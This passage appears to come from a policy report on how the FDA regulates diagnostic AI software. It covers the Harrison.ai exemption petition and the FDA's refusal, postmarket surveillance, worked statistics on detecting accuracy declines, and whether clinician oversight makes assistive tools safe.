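A company that wanted to sell autonomous software for mammograms could not normally use a CADe product as its predicate, even if the two contained the same neural network, because their intended uses differ. Autonomous software replaces the clinician's review. Under the FDA's definition, a medical image analyzer is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The definition for combined detection and diagnosis software likewise rules out replacing a clinician's complete review or judgement.

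Even if a company argued for a broader description of the intended use, such as "finding breast cancer on mammograms", its product would still raise different questions of safety, because no radiologist would look at the images in which it missed a cancer. The predicate's special controls would not fit either, since the company couldn't show improved reader performance for a product that works without readers.

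This is why IDx-DR needed a De Novo request even though many CAD products were already on the market, while the later EyeArt and AEYE-DS did not. The first company to automate the reading of chest X-rays or mammograms in the United States would probably also have to go through De Novo or premarket approval. Its competitors could follow more cheaply if the FDA put the new type of device in class II.

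### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced companies skip the 510(k) for many new radiology products. The request covered CADe, CADx, combined CADe/x and triage software, which the company said made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices (*Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*).

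To qualify, a company would need at least one earlier clearance. A triage clearance would count only towards other triage products, but a clearance for any of the other three types would cover all three of those types. A company with cleared software for wrist fractures could therefore have launched a lung-nodule detector without the FDA first reviewing the detector's evidence.

The exemption would not have removed the special controls, so the company would still have had to test the product. It would also have had to:

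- monitor the product's performance after sale;
- let users export its results and open the instructions within the software;
- sell only to sites that train their staff on the product and whose main users can interpret the images without it.

The FDA may exempt a class II device from the 510(k) requirement if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. If the agency doesn't answer a petition for exemption within 180 days, the petition counts as granted. The FDA published its notice on 29 December, took comments until 27 February 2026 and replied on 1 April, about three weeks before the deadline.

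### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai argued that slow, expensive review had created an "innovation gap" between the United States and other countries. American companies and hospitals tend to get software cleared for one or a few findings, while radiologists in Europe, Britain and Australia can use products that check for more than a hundred. The company said that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

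Reader studies are poorly suited to products that look for many findings. Suppose that software looks for 100 findings and that a study needs 50 positive scans for each. If few scans show more than one finding, the study needs almost 5,000 scans. With 24 readers who each interpret every scan twice, that is about 240,000 interpretations, or 25 times as many as in OsteoDetect's study. A company might reasonably drop the rarer findings rather than pay for such a study. In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Harrison.ai explained that it wanted more freedom to choose its test methods, including studies that cover many findings at once.

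Two other vendors supported the petition. Lunit said that repeating the 510(k) for every small update or new type of lesion adds less and less safety while raising costs. Quibim blamed the current system for a fragmented market of tools that each detect a single finding, but wanted mandatory transparency and user training in return for the exemption. Both companies stood to benefit from less review, but they may still be right about the cost.

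### Objections from radiologists and others

The American College of Radiology reported its members' concerns about the petition but did not oppose it outright, and it listed conditions under which an exemption might work. Members doubted that clearance of one CAD product showed that a company could develop others well. They also worried that hospitals would have to take over checking products without being paid for it. A large academic hospital might manage this, but a small practice would mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

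The College also saw that a company could exploit the proposed rules by getting a simple product cleared to qualify for the exemption, then launching something much more complex. To prevent this, it suggested requiring that the earlier clearance be for the same type of device and a similar kind of image. Experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT, but experience with flat chest X-rays could not count towards three-dimensional CT. The College also said that clearance of a narrow neural network should not count towards a product built on a general-purpose model, unless that product did a similarly narrow task.

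The College was also concerned about public information, because exempt products would have no 510(k) summary, which is usually the main source a hospital can consult before buying. It wanted a public summary for each exempt product instead, and a requirement that companies take part in an independent national registry of performance.

The Radiological Society of North America (2026) opposed the exemption. It pointed out that software for mammograms and software for lung nodules involve different patients, images and sources of error, so success with one does not predict success with the other. Even for a single use, a model that works in one hospital may do much worse in another. The society also warned that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, since a missed finding doesn't look like a malfunction.

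Opponents included a vendor, RevealDx, which said nobody had yet established how well post-sale surveillance works for these products. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, argued that the existing system was filtering out poor algorithms. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) objected that routine testing might reveal a fault only after it had harmed many patients.

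### Why the FDA refused

In its notice of the petition, the FDA (2025) listed the factors it generally considers before exempting a class II device. The device type should have no significant history of false claims or inherent risks, and the characteristics that make it safe and effective should be well established. Users should be able to detect any change in the device before it hurts someone, unless the change would not materially increase the risk. Changes should also be unlikely to move the device into another class.

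The FDA's denial dealt partly with manufacturers' competence. In the letter, which AuntMinnie describes, the agency wrote that holding a 510(k) clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the cleared product. Even a proficient company might not use the same processes next time, or those processes might not suit the next product. For example, developers of a CADe product have to test whether it finds lesions, while developers of a CADx product may have to test how well it scores a lesion that the radiologist has already picked out. The two tasks require different data, reference standards and clinical expertise.

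The agency supported this with its own records of all the 510(k)s it cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put every one of them on hold, stopping the review until the company resolved a problem. AuntMinnie reports that the reasons in each case included deficiencies in the test methods or results, but Harrison.ai, in its account of the letter, says "most cases". Many of the companies already had authorisation for another CAD product.

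These records are good evidence that companies don't learn from an earlier clearance how to satisfy the FDA at the first attempt. They are weaker evidence that the holds protected patients, because the FDA eventually cleared all these products and the published accounts don't show whether the companies had to improve the software, run a better study or just explain their statistics more clearly. An exemption would be much more dangerous if the software had needed improvement than if the statistics had only needed a clearer explanation.

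The FDA also rejected Harrison.ai's claim that radiologists can readily detect harmful changes in CAD software by looking at the images. A radiologist often doesn't know whether the patient has the disease when she reads the scan. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, she may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark is correct.

Detecting a change in the software's overall accuracy is harder still. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 30 show cancer. If an update cuts the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it will miss three more cancers a year. She might catch all three herself and still not realise that the software has got worse.

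The FDA also objected that manufacturers would judge the risks of their own products and decide what monitoring was proportionate, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate each plan. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency would not accept such plans as a substitute for review before sale. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency argued the law did not allow it to grant the exemption. The FDA suggested that companies discuss their plans with the agency early and use predetermined change control plans, which let them make specified updates without a new submission.

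### How Harrison.ai answered

Harrison.ai welcomed the FDA's suggestions but said that change control plans don't solve the main problem, which is how much evidence the agency demands for software with many findings. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it took the record of holds as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. If experienced companies keep failing to meet a standard, the standard may be unclear or excessive. The companies may also keep submitting weak studies, and the number of holds isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

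The company endorsed proposals from the public comments that the FDA accept more data from other countries, count faster reading as a clinical benefit, and use standalone tests instead of reader studies as the main evidence. The argument for standalone tests was that clinicians routinely verify the software's recommendations. The American College of Radiology had made a similar suggestion for products restricted to users who can interpret the images independently.

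This argument assumes that radiologists will use the software well, which is what a reader study is meant to test. A radiologist who is qualified to interpret a mammogram without help may still act on the software's false marks or stop searching when it marks nothing. Standalone tests could reasonably provide more of the evidence for rare findings, where a full reader study is impractical, if companies still tested how readers respond to the software on a sample of common findings.

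Harrison.ai also asked the FDA to record how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's intended use in response to the agency's feedback. The FDA tracks withdrawn applications and refusals, but not these changes. Such a record would help show how much useful software American patients are missing, though someone would also have to check whether the software had detected the removed findings accurately.

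## Postmarket surveillance and what it can detect

The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because it doubted that monitoring devices after sale could replace reviewing them beforehand. Postmarket surveillance, the collection of evidence about a device's safety and performance once it is on the market, includes several methods that detect different problems.

| Method | Who does the work | What it can pick up | What it tends to miss |
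|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients | Breakdowns, and injuries that someone blames on the device | Wrong results that nobody traces to the software |
| Recalls | Usually the manufacturer | Faults that someone has already found | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Ordered studies | The manufacturer, on the FDA's instructions | Accuracy or harm in ordinary patients | Anything outside the study's question |
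| European surveillance duties | The manufacturer, with checks by a notified body | Trends in complaints and incidents | Errors that lead to no complaint |
| Hospital monitoring | The hospital or a registry | Local changes in the software's output | Errors that the clinician shares |

### Adverse event reports and recalls

The FDA keeps adverse event reports in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients. Doctors' offices do not share the hospitals' duty, which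 leaves a gap in reporting on software that primary care practices use, such as IDx-DR.

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that breaks the law, for example because it is defective. For software, the company often sends out a patch while hospitals keep using the product. The FDA sorts both devices and recalls into three classes, but class I means the lowest risk for devices and the most serious problem for recalls, so a class II device can have a class I recall.

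### How a missed cancer goes unreported

Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram. The software does not mark a faint tumour, and the radiologist sees nothing suspicious and signs a normal report. Fifteen months later the woman feels a lump, and a biopsy at another hospital finds cancer.

When diagnostic software misses a cancer, the hospital using it may never learn of a later biopsy elsewhere that finds the disease. If it does learn of the biopsy, someone has to review the original image to identify the error. US mammography rules require this review once a facility learns of the cancer, so breast screening is better placed to detect missed diagnoses than most other uses of diagnostic software.

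The reviewers will probably ask whether the radiologist should have seen the tumour, because the radiologist made the diagnosis. The software was only an aid, and its instructions required the radiologist to examine the whole image. The hospital may not have kept the software's marks, and the company may have since replaced that version of the software.

Even a reviewer who suspects the software may not think the miss is reportable, because software with a labeled sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten when it works as designed. Only a comparison across many patients could show that the software now misses 15% of cancers instead of 10%, and MAUDE doesn't allow that comparison because it doesn't record how many patients each product examined.

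### What the counts of reports and recalls show

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports about machine-learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device itself.

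These figures describe what people noticed and reported. A corrupted image is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer on a good image, so the 82% can't show that bad data causes most errors. The study also predates most of the AI devices now on the market.

Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched for reports on AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023. A few products accounted for most of the 943 reports they found, and many devices had none. Reports often lacked basic information. The database also has no suitable category for some typical failures of AI, such as a loss of accuracy when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether these devices are safe.

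*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

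The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some avoidable faults. But the FDA's list includes scanners and other equipment in which AI plays a small part, so some of the recalls may have been unrelated to the AI. Large companies also sell more units, which gives customers more chances to find a fault, so a product may have no recalls because it has few users rather than because it is excellent.

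### Ordered studies and European duties

The FDA can order studies instead of waiting for reports. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can require a manufacturer to study a class II or III device already on the market if, among other grounds, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can normally require up to three years of surveillance. It can also require a study as part of an authorisation, as it did with DermaSensor, whose maker had to test the device further in groups with few melanomas in the original studies.

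A study ordered by the FDA can measure how often a device is wrong, which MAUDE can't, because investigators establish the correct diagnosis for every patient they enrol, including those with negative results. But the FDA must first suspect a problem or a gap in the evidence, and each study covers only one product for a limited time.

European law requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance plan and, unless it can justify an exception, to keep collecting clinical data. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes. All manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and must also report a significant rise in less serious ones.

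The duty to report trends could expose a gradual decline, but only if the company hears about the incidents. The woman with the missed tumour never filed a complaint about the software. Europe has also had no public equivalent of MAUDE.

### Predetermined change control plans

Software also changes after sale. A US manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised the change in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, their risks and the tests each new version must pass. For example, the FDA might allow a company to retrain its software on more scans if the new version is at least as accurate as the old one on a fresh test set.

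Covington notes that the first such plans appeared by 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2023) identifies eight CAD products that companies updated without such plans. Each update went through a new FDA submission, on average about a year after the previous clearance.

Nine of the 11 updates needed no new reader study. The two exceptions extended breast software to three-dimensional mammograms. When the maker of GI Genius added support for another company's endoscope, it replayed 40 videos and found that frame-level sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 86.5%. Replaying videos is a reasonable way to check that an update hasn't made the software worse, but it can't replace the kind of trial with doctors that the original product went through.

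Comparing two versions of an AI tool requires testing both on the same cases. AccipioIx, which flags bleeding in the brain, switched to a neural network, and its sensitivity rose from 92% to 97%. Each version's test used 360 scans, but the first set came from 30 sites and the second from 17, so some of the gain may come from easier scans in the second set.

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the unchanged software starts to miss tumours on the new scanner's images, the plan may never apply.

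### Monitoring by hospitals

A hospital can notice some problems within days by tracking how often the software flags a scan. Suppose a triage product usually flags 115 of every 1,000 head scans, and the figure drops to 60 after the hospital installs a new scanner. The hospital can see that something has changed without knowing which patients had a bleed. It would still have to find out whether the software had got worse or fewer patients had bleeds.

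A hospital can also compare the software's results with its radiologists' reports. The American College of Radiology's national registry, Assess-AI, works roughly this way and lets a hospital compare its results with those of others. But a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss will count as agreement. If radiologists start to defer to the software, agreement will rise even as the diagnoses get worse.

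Accreditors have begun to promote such checks. The College's voluntary ARCH-AI programme recognises imaging centres that keep an inventory of their AI products, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that recommends local testing and continued monitoring.

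In 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will perform in a changing clinic.

There is still no agreement on who should do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic hospitals examine their AI tools closely, but that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups have a good argument, since a manufacturer can pool results from all its customers and a small hospital has only its own. But the manufacturer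 can't find out what condition patients actually had unless hospitals send it their follow-up data.

### How many confirmed cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a product's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%, and an investigator wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of patients with confirmed disease that the investigator needs is:

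n = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 253

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of noticing. The table shows how many people the software would have to examine to reach 253 cases.

| Use | Share of people with the disease | People examined to reach 253 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 0.6% | About 42,000 |
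| Head scans for bleeding | 5% | About 5,100 |
| Diabetic eye screening | 10% | About 2,500 |

A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year sees about 60 cancers, so it would need more than four years to see 253. By then the decline would have caused the software to miss about 13 additional cancers. A hundred such hospitals together would reach 253 in just over two weeks, but would still have to wait a year or more to learn of cancers that everyone missed.

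The calculation also assumes that the old sensitivity was exactly 90%. If the investigator has to estimate it from earlier patients, the comparison needs about 540 cases from before the suspected decline and 540 from after it. Larger declines take far fewer cases to detect. If the old sensitivity is known, 69 cases are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

### What surveillance can learn in assistive and autonomous use

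In assistive use, the patient's outcome depends on both the software and the clinician, so a decline in the software may barely affect outcomes. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of cancers, the software finds 90%, and their misses are independent. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark, together they find 98%. If the software's sensitivity falls to 85%, they still find 97%. Detecting that change from the final diagnoses alone would require about 1,400 cancers, more than five times as many as with the software's own output.

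Patients benefit when the radiologist makes up for most of a decline in the software's accuracy. But their outcomes could also worsen while the software stays the same, perhaps because new radiologists join the hospital or the existing ones search less carefully. To tell whether the software or the radiologists' work has changed, the hospital has to store the software's output, the radiologist's final decision and, ideally, the radiologist's opinion before seeing the output. Few hospitals would record that initial opinion for every scan, because doing so would slow down the reading.

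An autonomous system produces one output per patient, with no clinician's judgment mixed in, so an expert can score each output against the stored image. The London investigators tested retinal systems this way on past screening visits.

A clinic that uses autonomous eye screening will learn from specialists which of its positive results were wrong, but disease the software misses may stay hidden until the patient loses some sight. To find these missed cases, the software's maker could have experts regrade a random sample of negative results. If 10% of patients have the disease and the software's specificity is 90%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% raises the share of negative results that are wrong from 1.2% to 1.8%. Experts would have to regrade roughly 2,400 negative results to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

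For a company whose software tests 100,000 patients a year, that is about 3% of the negatives, which seems affordable. The special controls for retinal software don't require it. Autonomous use is therefore easier to monitor than assistive use, but failing to monitor it is also more dangerous.

### How the FDA might test generative AI before sale

In its August 2026 discussion paper, which proposed the grid of independence and harm, the FDA also considers how to test generative AI devices. A product that accepts any question can have too many possible inputs for a company to test them all. The agency suggests an approach modeled on how doctors qualify, in which evaluators test a range of the device's skills and then observe how it applies them to patients.

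The "device benchmarking" stage resembles the exams. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups covering safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different conditions and patients, and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. A test might check whether the product recognises an emergency, indicates uncertainty or gives the same answer to a reworded question, or whether users can manipulate it into giving advice outside its intended use. A product that refuses too much would also fail. The company would choose the elements that fit its product, and would have to test the finished device rather than rely on scores for the underlying language model.

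The next stage, "clinical confirmation", could take five forms, from least to most demanding:

- running the product on real data from past patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a working clinic but nobody uses its output;
- conversations with actors who play patients;
- review of its work on real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

The FDA says that some devices might not need a prospective study. Shadow deployment, in which software runs on ordinary patients' data but clinicians never see the output, could provide good evidence for autonomous software because it shows what the product would have done. It can't show whether assistive software helps or misleads clinicians, which is what a reader study measures.

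The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of "competency" because a general competence score could imply human-like ability, which is a sensible worry about labelling. The Chamber wants tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. A language model can do well on a medical exam and still leave a collapsed lung out of a draft report, so a company selling report-drafting software should have to measure omissions directly.

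### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The most consequential question the FDA raises is whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of monitoring under consideration: repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for signs that performance is drifting.

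Repeating benchmarks and having clinicians review real cases would catch different problems. If a device runs on another company's language model and that company updates the model without warning, repeating the benchmarks could reveal the change overnight. It would not reveal that the hospital had begun to see sicker patients, because the benchmark cases stay the same. Clinicians reviewing real cases might notice that, but they would still miss a disease that only becomes apparent months later.

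Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product in one group of patients. The developer must also pay for the study before earning any revenue, which can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such firms and stands to gain, but it is right that a study before sale can't test later versions.

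The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the risk while the company gathers evidence, and the 253-case example shows how long that can take for a rare disease. A company also has less reason to look hard for faults once it is earning money from the product, and removing a product from hundreds of hospitals is harder than refusing to clear it.

Lenz also writes that the FDA may need new legal authority to enforce the monitoring proposals, a question the agency expressly leaves open. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Its April refusal of Harrison.ai's petition is consistent with that.

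Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for data collected afterward seems reasonable for a product whose mistakes come to light quickly and do limited harm, if the company must store every output and someone independent checks a sample. It is much harder to defend for cancer screening, where the missing evidence would take years to collect. A 510(k) clearance ordinarily has no expiry date, so making it expire unless the company delivers the promised data would also make the arrangement more credible.

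The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade on a small scale, in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot lets selected US manufacturers supply digital health devices to patients before authorisation, according to the FDA's page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The devices must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk. They must also be for use in ACCESS, a new Medicare payment programme for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

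For these devices, the FDA may choose not to enforce the premarket authorisation requirement. It may also waive the usual rules for investigational devices, potentially including those on informed consent and ethics review. In return, it looks for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help, a plan to collect and analyse data from real patients, and interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects participating manufacturers to apply for authorisation eventually, using what they have learned. The agency plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

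The FDA announced Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot in July 2026 and had chosen four participants by late August, according to MedTech Dive. Most of the products help manage a condition instead of diagnosing one. For example, Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. Dexcom's glucose programme is closer to diagnosis because one of its intended uses is to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses.

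The pilot focuses on whether patients' health improves, which most studies of diagnostic software never measure. But patients often join a programme when their condition is at its worst, and some would have improved anyway, so the results will be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Better blood sugar among participants would also be weak evidence of how accurately Dexcom's programme screens for diabetes. To find out how many cases the programme misses, Dexcom would have to give a standard blood test to people whose results look normal as well as to those it flags. Results come back within days, so Dexcom could count missed cases far sooner than a company that sells cancer-screening software.

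## The argument that human oversight makes the software safe

Regulators often ask for less evidence about diagnostic software when a clinician makes the final decision, because she can catch its mistakes. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The clinician notices enough of the software's errors.
2. The performance that investigators measure in studies carries over to practice.
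3. Clinicians continue to use the software as an assistant.
4. Therefore, assistive use needs less evidence about the software itself than autonomous use does.

This argument is reasonable and fairly modest. The clinician doesn't have to catch every error, only enough that patients do better than they would without the software. The conclusion is only that assistive software needs less testing. A reader study also seems to settle the matter directly, because it measures the clinician and the software together. If radiologists find more cancers with a product than without it, the product's accuracy by itself seems not to matter.

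A reader study describes how particular readers worked under particular conditions, so applying its result to a hospital requires premises 2 and 3. If radiologists in a busy hospital search less carefully than the study's readers did, or the hospital stops asking them to look at scans that the software has cleared, what happens to patients depends more on the software's own accuracy. A regulator who didn't ask much about that accuracy will know little about it.

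### The FDA's order on skin-cancer devices

The FDA used a version of this argument in March 2026, when it moved MelaFind and Nevisense from class III to class II. Dermatologists use these devices when they want more information before deciding whether to biopsy a lesion they already find suspicious. They can order the biopsy whatever the result. But if the device wrongly classifies a melanoma as harmless and the dermatologist believes the result, the cancer goes untreated.

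Most of the 2022 advisory panel had wanted more information first, and some members opposed the move altogether. Panel members also disagreed about how much the dermatologist's role reduced the risk. Some thought a false negative could still be very dangerous, even though the devices only add to ordinary care.

The FDA replied that it already had enough information from published studies, its own databases of adverse events and recalls, and the records of MelaFind's approval, including a 2010 panel's discussions. The databases add little, since a missed melanoma rarely leads to a report about the device. The agency also noted that the law lets it write special controls based on a single device, and it had two. This shows that the FDA was allowed to act, but it doesn't resolve the panel's doubts about the evidence.

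The FDA relied partly on human oversight when it said that it could set adequate controls, "particularly as the intended use of the devices is limited to adjunctive use", and that standalone use would carry greater risks. It gave the same reason for not requiring the reports on minor changes that come with premarket approval. Many people who wrote to support the move also argued that the devices only assist a physician. Some of them somewhat weakened premise 3 by adding that the devices would be suitable for general screening or triage, which the FDA said was outside the approved uses and would need more data.

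### What the FDA still requires

The order relaxed procedures more than it relaxed the evidence of accuracy. A manufacturer no longer has to submit a full description of its manufacturing methods, and the FDA saw no need to inspect factories before sale. But under the new special controls:

- physicians must be more accurate with the device than without it;
- the device alone must detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, such as melanomas, or the manufacturer must give a clinical justification for a lower figure;
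- the manufacturer must justify the device's specificity, since a device that called every lesion dangerous would have perfect sensitivity;
- the manufacturer must confirm the results with surveillance after sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

One commenter asked for a stricter rule on sensitivity, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%. A device tested on 100 melanomas would then need to find about 96 of them. The regulation doesn't specify this requirement.

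These controls partly address the three premises. The comparison of aided and unaided physicians is relevant to the first. On the second, the FDA acknowledged that physicians' accuracy with a device may change over time or differ from what a retrospective study found, and surveillance could reveal this.

The third premise has the weakest support. The FDA lists overreliance as a risk, including cases where a physician acts on the device's output alone. Its remedies are warnings in the labelling, a description of the training users need, and a human factors assessment, which tests whether the intended users can operate the device safely. A dermatologist could pass such a test and still rely on the device too heavily at the end of a long clinic.

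The 90% minimum would protect patients even if all three premises were false. It is also stricter than the FDA's special controls for autonomous retinal software, which set no minimum accuracy. The agency therefore accepted the premises but only part of the conclusion usually drawn from them.

However, the two strongest controls, the 90% minimum and surveillance, both have exceptions. The regulation also lets a manufacturer combine data collected before and after the device goes on sale to show that it makes physicians more accurate. The FDA generally expects the manufacturer to finish enrolling patients within three years after it approves the study plan. Until then, dermatologists may be using a device with incomplete evidence, particularly for groups in which skin cancer is rare.

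The agency refused to extend this device type to general practitioners because it considers a trained clinician's assessment important for safe use. DermaSensor, which is meant for general practitioners, belongs to a separate device type that is also in class II, although the argument's first premise is harder to defend for physicians with less training in skin cancer.

### A worked example with 100 cancers

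Suppose 100 patients have cancer. The software alone would miss 10 of them, and the clinician alone would miss 15. How many they miss together depends on how she responds to the software.

| Who decides, and how | Cancers missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 15 |
| Software alone | 10 |
| Both, with independent errors, and either can raise the alarm | 1.5 |
| Clinician accepts 60% of the software's misses and overrides 5% of its correct alarms | 10.5 |
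| Clinician accepts all of the software's misses and overrides 5% of its correct alarms | 14.5 |

The third row shows the ideal case. The clinician examines the 10 cancers that the software missed as carefully as if she were working alone, and she misses 15% of them, or 1.5. This result assumes that her errors are independent of the software's. If she would also have missed all 10 when working alone, the pair will miss all 10, however careful she is.

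Acting whenever either the clinician or the software raises an alarm also means acting on the false alarms of both. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and their errors are independent, together they will flag 19%. A clinician who overrides some of the software's alarms is usually trying to avoid acting on false ones.

In the fourth row, the clinician has the last word. She accepts the software's all-clear for 60% of the cancers it misses, and she dismisses 5% of its correct alarms:

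Cancers missed = (10 × 0.60) + (90 × 0.05) = 6 + 4.5 = 10.5

This is clearly better than the 15 she would miss alone, but slightly worse than the 10 the software would miss alone. She catches four patients the software missed but overrides its correct alarms for 4.5 others. The software raises nine correct alarms for every miss, so overriding even a small share of those alarms can outweigh catching a much larger share of the misses. If she still accepted 60% of the misses, she would have to override fewer than 4.4% of the correct alarms for the pair to do better than the software alone.

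Such results are not unusual. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone and improve it when the human was. The review was not limited to medicine, so it can't show how often this happens in diagnosis.

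### What a passing reader study shows

A reader study of this software would compare the clinician's 15 misses without it to her 10.5 with it. Sensitivity would rise from 85% to 89.5%. If specificity did not fall much and the study was large enough, the product would pass, and it should, because the clinician's patients are better off when she uses it.

But the study would not show that she is good at catching the software's errors. In the last row of the table she catches none of them, and the pair still misses slightly fewer cancers than she would alone. The software is more sensitive than she is, so she can improve just by following it. A large enough study could detect even that improvement.

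This matters for premise 1 because a pass says little about what would happen if the software were less accurate. With independent errors and either able to raise the alarm, each additional cancer that the software missed would add only 0.15 to the total. With the clinician in the fourth row it would add 0.55, because she accepts 60% of misses but would have overridden only 5% of correct alarms. Suppose that a new camera doubles the software's misses from 10 to 20 and she treats its results as before:

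Cancers missed = (20 × 0.60) + (80 × 0.05) = 12 + 4 = 16

She would now do worse with the software than without it, as she would whenever it missed more than about 18 cancers in 100. She might become more sceptical as the software got worse, but only if she noticed the decline, and the FDA's reply to Harrison.ai doubted that users would readily notice.

A minimum for the software's own sensitivity, like the 90% in the skin-cancer order, therefore makes sense. It leaves some margin of safety even if clinicians catch fewer errors than hoped.

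Investigators could test oversight more directly by separately reporting how readers did on the cases the software got wrong. This would require many more such cases than an ordinary reader study contains.

The example counts only missed cancers. The clinician may also prevent false alarms or notice a different disease, so the figures of 10.5 and 10 do not show that she should leave the decision to the software. But if she is there to catch the software's misses, somebody should measure whether she catches them.

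### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems face the Act's strictest requirements and include diagnostic software that a notified body must assess before sale.

According to Bauer's summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing the system must know its strengths and limits and read its results correctly. They must guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when it is wrong, and be free to reject a result or shut the system down. Another article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

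Article 15 of the Act sets separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a manufacturer cannot offer oversight in exchange for weaker evidence of accuracy. Lawmakers also named automation bias in the Act, acknowledging that premise 1 can fail.

Enforcing Article 14 will be difficult. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that it requires a person who is actually able to override the system, and that outsiders cannot observe this ability. An inspector can check that a hospital appointed and trained a radiologist, but this is poor evidence that she would reject a convincing wrong answer. Her ability to do so also tends to fade when the software is good, since she rarely needs it.

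Bauer concludes that a provider can credibly vouch for human oversight only by promising to pay when it fails. That may be true of many expert services, but in diagnosis a hospital can test oversight more directly. It could give its radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, pair some with wrong software outputs, and count how many of those errors the radiologists catch.

### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

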